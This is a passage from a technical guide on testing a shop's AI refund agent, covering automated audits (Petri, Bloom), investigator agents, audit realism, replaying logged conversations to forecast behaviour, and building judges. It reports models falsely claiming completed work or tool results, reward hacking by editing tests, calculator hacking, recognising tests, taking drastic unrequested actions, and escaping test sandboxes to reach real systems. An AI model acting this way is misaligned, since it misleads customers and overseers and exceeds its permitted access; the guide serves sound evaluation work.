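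Anthropic's first test covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions, and one result shows how testers can follow up on a discovery. Several models, placed as agents in fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing they found in the files. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that the behaviour depended heavily on how much freedom the system prompt gave the model and whether the company's leaders were complicit. Some models even tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Someone writing a test template would be unlikely to include this case, and it suggests that the models were responding partly to how the story was set up.

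### Versions 2 and 3

Auditors often write scenarios that look like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if the move looks implausible. The developers also added names, places and background to the existing seeds so that the auditor had less to invent, and wrote 70 new seeds, for a total of 181.

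The changes made models less likely to remark that they were being tested, but also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the traces, the developers concluded that this was likely because the more realistic scenarios buried the opportunity to misbehave under routine material, and some models never noticed it. A lower score can therefore mean that a model overlooked the opportunity.

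Version 3 of Petri came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, the new version separates the auditor from the target so that users can change either one, and brings in a companion tool called Bloom. It also has an add-on, Dish, which runs the target inside a real coding harness such as Claude Code. The target then gets the harness's own system prompt and tool definitions, according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*. The auditor still makes up most tool results, and it rewrites details inserted by the harness, such as the working directory, if they would contradict the scenario.

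The separation matters to the shop because a standard Petri audit tests the model with a prompt and tools that the auditor wrote, rather than testing the shop's product. To find faults in the harness, the shop would have to connect its own agent as the target, much as Dish does for coding agents.

### Bloom: many scenarios from one description

Petri explores a situation that somebody has described, whereas Bloom starts from a behaviour and generates the situations itself. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages. If the shop entered "the agent reports a refund it has not made", a model would first write an account of how this might happen and why it matters. It would then devise scenarios, each with a simulated customer, a system prompt and a set of tools. An auditor would play out every scenario, and a judge would score each trace from 1 to 10. Meridian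 Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a version that runs inside Petri, in which the early stages write the seed instructions and the scoring guide, and Petri carries out the remaining stages.

Bloom's main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured it for four behaviours in 16 models, using three sets of 100 runs for each combination of behaviour and model. They had no true rates to compare with, so they wrote ten system prompts that each gave a model one odd habit, and tested whether Bloom could distinguish the prompted model from the same model without the prompt. It did so for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the unprompted model showed about as often.

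The choice of auditor made a large difference. One planted habit was to grow increasingly enthusiastic as the conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by only about one point, compared with about six for other auditors. A team using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit wasn't there.

Gupta and colleagues also warn that Bloom is better suited to matters of judgement, such as sycophancy, than to questions of fact, such as whether an agent completed its task. To test for false refund reports, the shop could use Bloom to write the scenarios and its own code to compare each message with the tool calls.

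### Models trained to find failures

Petri's auditor adapts within one audit but starts the next from scratch. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model to do the searching. Their investigator receives a response y that the tester wants to see and produces a prompt x meant to bring it out. Its basic reward is log pₘ(y | x), the log probability that the target gives y after x. Two further terms in the objective favour variety and prompts that read as normal language.

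It is hard to find a prompt that produces a given response, so the researchers started with pairs that were easy to collect. They recorded the target's replies to many ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. They then had the investigator propose several prompts for each desired response and trained it to prefer those that made the response more likely.

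At that point, some investigators settled on the single strategy of writing "Repeat after me" followed by the desired text. This produces the response but is useless to a tester. If the shop was testing for the sentence "I have refunded €80", a prompt that dictates it would count as a success. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds would have produced. This pushed the investigator towards other strategies, such as opening with a heading or summary that the response naturally continues.

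On part of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the investigators succeeded in every case against Llama-3.1 8B and in 98% against the larger Llama-3.3 70B. They also induced false statements in 85% of attempts. That rate measures the investigator's skill, and the target's ordinary error rate could be far lower. The method needs the target's token probabilities and retraining for each new target, so few product teams will find it practical.

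Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, get some of the same benefit without training. Their auditor revises its strategy after seeing how earlier attempts scored. They also change how the target picks its words, by adding two sets of log-probabilities:

log p(token | conversation) + β · log p(token | conversation, instruction to misbehave)

Both come from the same model, and β sets how strongly the instruction counts. A filter removes tokens that the model would hardly ever choose without the instruction. The method drew out more of the unwanted behaviour than plain Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. It produces examples of what a model could plausibly write, which a team can study or use for training. A team can't use them to estimate how often the model would write such text, because the method deliberately changes the probabilities.

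### How realistic the audits are

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a judge two traces, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. If the judge could not tell the traces apart, the win rate would be about 50%.

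Their main experiment used five scenarios in which a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and forbids changes to the tests, but one test is impossible to pass. An agent that edits the test anyway is reward hacking, meaning that it achieves the measured goal while defeating its purpose. The researchers ran ten audits per scenario with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. Ordinary Petri had a win rate of 4.6%. When they gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the win rate rose to 32.8%. The judge's reasoning also mentioned much less often that the audit looked "too clean".

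Real material did not help everywhere. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material brought it to only 19.3%, because the situation itself looked like a test. The judge was also more suspicious of real conversations when they were harmful or strange, so even a flawless audit of such a subject might not reach 50%.

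A refund request is a very ordinary situation, so the shop should have less of that kind of trouble. The customer's messages are more likely to be the difficulty. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real user messages as inspiration for chat scenarios about sycophancy, realism did not improve much. The comparison also used small samples of real use, and one of the two sets consisted of 25 of the first author's own coding sessions.

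Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use the target model to make its own audit more realistic. Before each move, the auditor drafts a message or tool result, a copy of the target criticises it, and the auditor revises it. Another copy of the target then chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main setting, four drafts each go through two rounds of criticism, revision and selection, and a knockout between the resulting versions decides which one to use. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6 as the target, and from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It rose only from 2% to 7% with Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5, so the strongest models can still easily identify even the improved audits.

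In the more realistic audits, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed and skipped approval steps during long tasks, which are the shop's two worries. The ordinary audits were shorter and gave it fewer chances to do either. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less in the realistic audits. Much of its bad behaviour in ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios no longer contained the blatant triggers for them.

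Making the audits more realistic also made them drift from their seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms seldom took the purpose of the test into account. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing on longer audits with many branches, the worst branch showed more misbehaviour than the realistic audits did. A team that only wants examples of failure may do better with more attempts, while a team that suspects its model behaves better during tests has more reason to use realistic audits.

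### Results that depend on the auditor's material

If real codebases make audits more believable, they might also change what the target does. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with tests. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found otherwise with newer models. They gave Petri's auditor either a real codebase or traces of the target on a related benchmark, together with the benchmark's abstract, and had three judges score reward hacking from 1 to 10. The mean scores, from about 20 audits each, were:

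| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash scores from 1.4 to 7.0, depending on which model audits it and what that auditor has read. The codebase clearly lowered the scores only when Grok was the auditor, because scores for the other two pairs were already close to the minimum.

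Benchmark traces raised scores, but Slater and colleagues recovered most of the increase with only the abstract, so the auditor seems to have benefited mainly from a clearer description of what to look for. The increase from the traces disappeared when they repeated the experiment with Kissane and colleagues' seed instructions and their own judges, though the codebase still lowered scores in three of four pairs. With Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no grading, the differences were no longer significant, so the two studies may disagree partly because Kissane and colleagues used a coarser scale. For sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, neither the traces nor the codebase had a consistent effect.

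Nobody yet knows why a codebase lowers the scores. It may tie the auditor to a less provocative scenario, in which case audits with a codebase miss failures. Or the target may cut fewer corners when the work looks real, in which case audits without a codebase exaggerate failures. A team can at least try several auditors before settling on one, as Slater and colleagues recommend, and record the auditor, its materials and the seed instructions beside every score.

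### Why an auditor's rate is not a rate in use

Prevalence depends on how often each kind of situation arises as well as on what the agent does in it. If s stands for a kind of situation,

prevalence = Σ P(s in use) × P(failure | s)

An audit replaces the mix of situations in real use with one the auditor chooses. Suppose the refund tool returns an error in 1% of real conversations, and the agent then falsely confirms the refund 20% of the time. In the other 99%, it makes a false claim 0.1% of the time. The prevalence of false claims is 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.3%. An auditor that wants to see false claims will break the tool in most of its scenarios. If it does so in 80% of them, it will find a rate of 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.001, or about 16%, which is more than 50 times the prevalence for the same agent.

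Anthropic says the absolute scores in its *Petri 2.0* are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". In later work, Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

A team that knew how often each situation arises could try to correct the mix, but it would still have to account for the auditor's persistence. If the agent fails 5% of the time in one attempt and the auditor can roll back and try eight independent branches, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Bloom's auditor has no rollback, but it keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns. In Skapars and Manino's experiments, running each scenario eight times and keeping the worst result more than doubled the average score for one behaviour. Real customers don't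 usually coordinate attempts like this, although a fraudster might.

Comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates if the auditor, seeds and budget stay the same, but they can shift too. Gupta and colleagues tested how consistently Bloom ranked four Claude models for bias in their own favour. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly and 0 when there is no agreement. When they varied how much reasoning the auditor did, W was only 0.38. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably.

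A single trace in which the shop's real agent confirms a refund after an error proves that the behaviour exists, however rare it is, and the engineers can keep that scenario as a test for later versions. An audit that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. The agent may be sound, but it is also possible that the auditor tested it poorly or that the agent detected the test.

### How much testing is enough

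Programmers judge a conventional test suite partly by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The shop can measure coverage for its harness, but the measure is useless for the model, because nearly every request runs through the same code with different numbers. A single message about a kettle would cover almost all of that code. Researchers have tried counting the internal units of a neural network that a test activates, but this doesn't show whether the tests include a difficult refund request.

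The team could instead count the requirements that its tests cover. A test of the approval rule should count only if the run gave the agent a reason to refund more than €100, since otherwise the agent satisfies the rule by default. This count reveals rules that no test has exercised, but it treats a rule as covered after a test with one polite customer, even though the agent might behave differently with an angry one.

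Testers can also generate cases by combining the features of a situation. If a refund case has six features, such as the order value, the outcome of the tool call and the customer's mood, and each has four possible values, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different features. But people choose the features, so the tests will leave out any that nobody has thought of, such as a forwarded email from the courier.

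Bloom has a setting for variety. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each, and a judge model's ratings of variety closely followed the setting. But variety within a set doesn't show what the set leaves out, and the model that writes the scenarios favours some kinds over others. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried.

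None of these counts has become an accepted standard, because nobody has shown that a higher value reliably means fewer surprises after release. Planting known faults and counting how many the tests detect is a more direct measure. Gupta and colleagues in effect did this with their ten odd habits, and AuditBench offers a larger set of models with hidden behaviours for the same purpose. The shop could do it on a small scale by having one engineer secretly delete the approval rule from the prompt, make the refund tool report false successes, or swap in an old returns policy. If the tests miss the deleted approval rule, the team knows which tests to write next. If they catch everything, the planted faults may have been easier to find than the ones already in the product.

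## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Suppose the shop wants to move its refund agent to a newer model. An audit's failure rate won't show how often customers will receive false refund reports, but the shop's logs contain the situations that customers actually create. The shop can cut off a logged conversation just before one of the agent's replies and have the new model write that reply.

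OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and published a large study of it in June 2026. The study tested whether a model's replies in the replayed conversations could forecast, before its release, how it would behave.

### From logs to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
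2. Have the candidate model write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze a grading procedure for each behaviour, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

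Because the sampling is uniform, failed refund calls appear in the prefixes about as often as they do in the shop's real conversations. Freezing the graders keeps a change in grading criteria from looking like a forecasting error in the last step.

In the study's notation, X → Y means model X's replies to prefixes from model Y's conversations. The rate of behaviour c in those replies, r_c(X → Y), is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate of c once X is in use.

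### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven involved disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. They fixed the final forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

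They first checked whether deployment simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts for seven. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model scored 0% unsafe, so the prompts predicted no change. Including smaller changes narrows the gap, with deployment simulation right for 20 of 27 and the Challenging Prompts for 16.

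The forecasts of actual rates were less consistent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or about 7. Some of the errors for GPT-5.4 were much larger, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
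|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed work it has not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is closest to the shop's false refund reports. The rate tripled, and the simulation predicted it almost exactly. In the third row, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a much better forecast than the simulation did.

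Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with that assumption across all 20 behaviours. For a forecast p, and K cases among N replies, they calculated the loss

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. Simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was no better. Its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking more than cancelled its success with tool results. Many rates had barely moved between the two models, which made the old rate hard to beat. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation came closer for eight.

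The shop won't know in advance which rates will change, but it can compare each forecast with the current rate and have someone read the replayed replies wherever the two differ sharply.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers knew of no other new misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Their automated audit of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the audit in retrospect.

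The simulation later did badly at forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Either the prefixes or the replay environment could have caused this. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The full error is then a product of two ratios:

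forecast / actual = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio isolates the effect of the prefixes by comparing the same model on old and new prefixes in the same replay environment. The second isolates the effect of the environment by comparing replayed and real replies to the same kind of traffic. The two effects can offset each other, so if old prefixes double a rate and the replay environment halves it, the forecast will look perfect.

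The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through a different pipeline from the one that served ChatGPT users. They have since corrected this.

The shop can run the same check before it trusts any forecast. Suppose its current model makes false refund claims in three of every 1,000 logged replies, but in only one of every 1,000 when the shop replays the same conversations. If there are enough conversations to rule out chance, the replay must differ from the product. Perhaps it lacks a policy page, or its refund tool never fails.

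OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misrepresenting completed work. To forecast changes, OpenAI replayed both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulations, so that faults affecting both would tend to cancel. It predicted that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its pipeline so much. To complete the fifth step, a team has to keep the old measurement procedure running until it has the results.

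### Whether the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of evaluation awareness, with GPT-5.2 as the target model. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or a test. One monitor searched the target's written reasoning for statements that the conversation was an alignment evaluation. Another looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the model.

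| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment evaluations, 0% in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulations closely match real use, as expected, because everything before the final reply comes from a real conversation.

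A growing problem with purpose-built tests is that models can recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late checkpoints of one training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed still more signs of awareness.

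When OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, metagaming was almost exactly as common as in real use. But a monitor can count metagaming only when the model writes it down. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, so it may also recognise some tests without mentioning them.

### Keeping the candidate away from live systems

Replaying a chat assistant's conversations requires only text, but the refund agent's next step may be a tool call. If the shop connected the candidate to the real refund program, replaying last month's conversations could pay last month's customers a second time. It could also cause the failures the shop is trying to forecast, such as a refund to the wrong person.

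In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests of its models' cybersecurity skills and also found failures of isolation. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access.

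According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The first search of the transcripts missed some runs with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August.

These models were attempting hacking exercises with their usual cyber safeguards switched off, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a refund agent would do anything comparable. But they do show that a sentence in the prompt cannot isolate a test. The shop should block network access using controls outside the model and keep live payment credentials out of the test environment. It should also check those barriers itself, even if a contractor runs the tests. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*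 (2026) reports that Anthropic's own changes included hardened sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted programs) and real-time monitoring.

### Simulating the tools

The shop could give the new model the tool results from the original conversation, but this works only while the new model makes the same calls as the old one. If the old model looked up an order and the new one checks the courier's records first, the log has no result for that call.

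Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, where one task can involve hundreds of calls. They gave the simulator four aids, each of which has an equivalent for the refund agent:

| Aid | What it adds | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | The same call can get the same result, and temporary failures can recur | The logged replies of the refund tool, including errors |
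| A copy of the code as it stood at the time | The simulator can run commands on the copy and return the actual output | A copy of the order and payment records from that moment |
| A database of calls and results from other runs | Examples of what each tool normally returns | Past replies from the refund and look-up tools |
| Read-only access to network services | Current information for calls that the log doesn't cover | The courier's tracking service |

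Only the simulator has this access. If the candidate tries to delete a customer's account, the simulator returns a plausible reply and no account is deleted. Reproducing the original errors is especially important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

The researchers measured realism with a win rate like the one for audits. A judge model compared real and simulated continuations of the same task, and the simulated one won 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and 49.5% with all of them. The aids appeared to help individually, and more in combination.

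Even if a judge can't spot the simulation, the candidate may behave differently in real use. The researchers had also improved the simulator's and the judge's prompts against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. In the later test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the judge, the simulated run won 42% of comparisons.

Comparing the forecasts with real use is a better test. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. When OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company, it found increases of similar size. In September, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

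Simulated tools also let evaluators test actions that would be unacceptable on a real system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in which language models produced every tool result and no real network was reachable. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its actions. The scenarios were invented, so they lacked the real history that makes a replayed conversation convincing.

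### Teams with few or no logs

A shop that hasn't launched its agent has no conversations to replay, and outside researchers seldom have access to a company's private conversations. WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a partial substitute. Its participants received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They graded the new replies in 19 categories and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT use. About 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The estimates are too imprecise for a promise to customers, but they can distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 500 replies from one that occurs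 once in 50,000. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in these conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year.

Recent logs give better forecasts. In Williams and colleagues' comparison across three models, the average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would show less of a behaviour in use, compared with 50% for guessing.

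In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that gap, because the mean error for all eight misalignment categories, six of them agentic, was only a factor of 3.6. The weakness still makes sense, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

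Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the mean error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a judge can't easily tell that a confident answer hides doubt without seeing the reasoning.

The shop could use WildChat to compare the general habits of two models, as Sheahan and Carroll did with models from four companies, but it would learn almost nothing about refunds. To test how a model handles refunds, the shop could start with audits and generated cases, run a small pilot in which staff approve every payment, and replay the pilot's conversations whenever it considers a new model. A few hundred conversations would reveal only common failures, but they would involve the shop's own prompt, tools and customers.

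### Rare failures, new uses and private data

Even OpenAI's samples were too small for some risks. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, however serious it is.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky situations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. For example, the shop could replay every logged conversation in which a refund call failed, along with a small random share of the rest. It could then estimate the new model's overall rate of undesired behaviour by weighting the rate in each group by that group's share of the logs. This still wouldn't help with situations that have never appeared in the logs.

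New uses cause a similar problem. If the new model can book a courier, customers will start asking about collection times, but last month's prefixes will contain few such requests. Holidays and product changes can also alter the mix of requests. In OpenAI's data, the rates of many behaviours varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers now think that the most recent conversations may be the best source of prefixes.

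A replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the customer would respond. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates. More turns may matter for a refund agent, which might refuse an unapproved €140 refund at first and give in after the customer's third complaint. The logs contain third complaints, but those follow refusals written by the old model.

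Privacy limits which conversations a team can use. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, and removed identifying information automatically. They also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, which their system couldn't process, so their results best represent the remaining traffic. If the shop also left out attachments, its test would miss conversations in which customers send photos of broken kettles. Removing names and order numbers can also break the agent's look-ups, which depend on them. The shop would have to replace each name or number with an invented value and use that value consistently in the messages, the tool results and the copied records. Otherwise, the new model would fail to find orders that the old one found.

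## Deciding whether an output breaks a requirement

Generated tests and replayed conversations give the shop many traces, and it needs an oracle to identify the runs that break a requirement. An oracle can also be wrong. If it accepts any message that sounds as though the refund went through, the shop will measure a low failure rate and release a bad agent.

### From code to human judgement

The main kinds of oracle, from the strictest to the one that leaves most to interpretation, are:

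| Oracle | Example for the refund agent | Properties it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Code assertion on one message or tool call | Rejects a refund call for another customer's order | Forbidden actions, required formats |
| Check of the resulting state | Looks in the payment record for exactly one refund of €80 | Conditions on the final state |
| Assertion over the trace | Confirms that approval came before the refund, and adds up refunds on the same order | Required order of steps, limits on a running total |
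| Comparison with a reference | Compares the agent's answer about return deadlines with one that staff wrote | Questions with a known correct answer |
| Judge with a rubric | Decides whether a message blames the customer for the damage | Meaning and quality of the text |
| Human | Reads the trace and decides | New, disputed or serious cases, and labels for checking a judge |

Any of these oracles can check frequency limits and metamorphic relations when applied to more than one run. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Donheiser, 2026) makes its main distinction between checks that code can make, such as whether the agent called the right tool, and questions of quality that need a judge.

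If code can check a property, it is usually a better choice than a language model judge. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate desktop software, compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 tasks. A program that read the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while a language model judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller for individual checklist items (97.3% against 92.2%), but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. The program could read the result directly, while the judge often had to infer it from a narrow window of a terminal. These figures are for the final version of the program, so a team's first attempt may do worse.

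Code can also be too strict. A state check that looks for a card refund will fail a run in which the customer asked for store credit and got it. The shop should read some of the runs that its code rejects, and some that it accepts, before trusting the count.

Some properties need two oracles. To detect false refund reports, the shop can ask a judge whether the message reports a refund and for what amount, then have code compare the answer with the payment record.

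People also miss defects, even though teams use human labels as the standard for checking judges. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently labelled 80 test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. They agreed on 90% of the conversations (a kappa of 0.61), but one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked.

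### Building a judge

A judge consists of a model and a prompt that states the property, defines pass and fail, and supplies the trace. Each judge should check one property. "Explains the refusal clearly and doesn't blame the customer" needs two judges, because a message can meet one requirement and fail the other.

A coarse rubric can hide the cause of a failure, as it did for the ordering agent in Zhang and colleagues' study. The judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, used the brand's voice and personalised the reply. It could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and did so in 125 of 220 test conversations. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation. In 113 of those cases the judge marked the conversation down for brand voice, so anyone reading only the scores would have tried to fix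 the agent's tone.

The automatic gate passed all 220 conversations because its programmers had connected it only to crashes and hard-coded assertions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defects and the surrounding system discards its notes. That is probably true of many notes, but the judge wrote a note in 57% of conversations, while their two annotators found defects in 11% and 19% of their sample. Many of the notes may be false alarms, and a gate that acted on all of them could block many good conversations.

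To build a judge for messages that blame the customer, the shop could proceed as follows:

1. Write the question and settle the borderline cases. "You must have dropped it" fails, and "Was the box damaged when it arrived?" passes.
2. Have two people label traces without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements. If their criteria drift, they go back and relabel the earlier traces.
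3. Divide the labelled traces into three sets: a few examples for the prompt, a development set for revising it, and a held-out set that nobody uses until the prompt is final.
4. Run the finished judge once on the held-out set.
5. Freeze the model version, prompt and settings, and repeat the validation if any of them changes.

Variations of one test scenario should all go into the same set. Otherwise the held-out set will contain near copies of the traces that the engineers used to improve the prompt, and the judge will look better than it is.

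The result should give the judge's *sensitivity* (Se), the share of truly failing runs that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp), the share of truly acceptable runs that it passes. A useless judge can still have high raw agreement with human labels. If 3% of messages blame the customer, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the human labels 97% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

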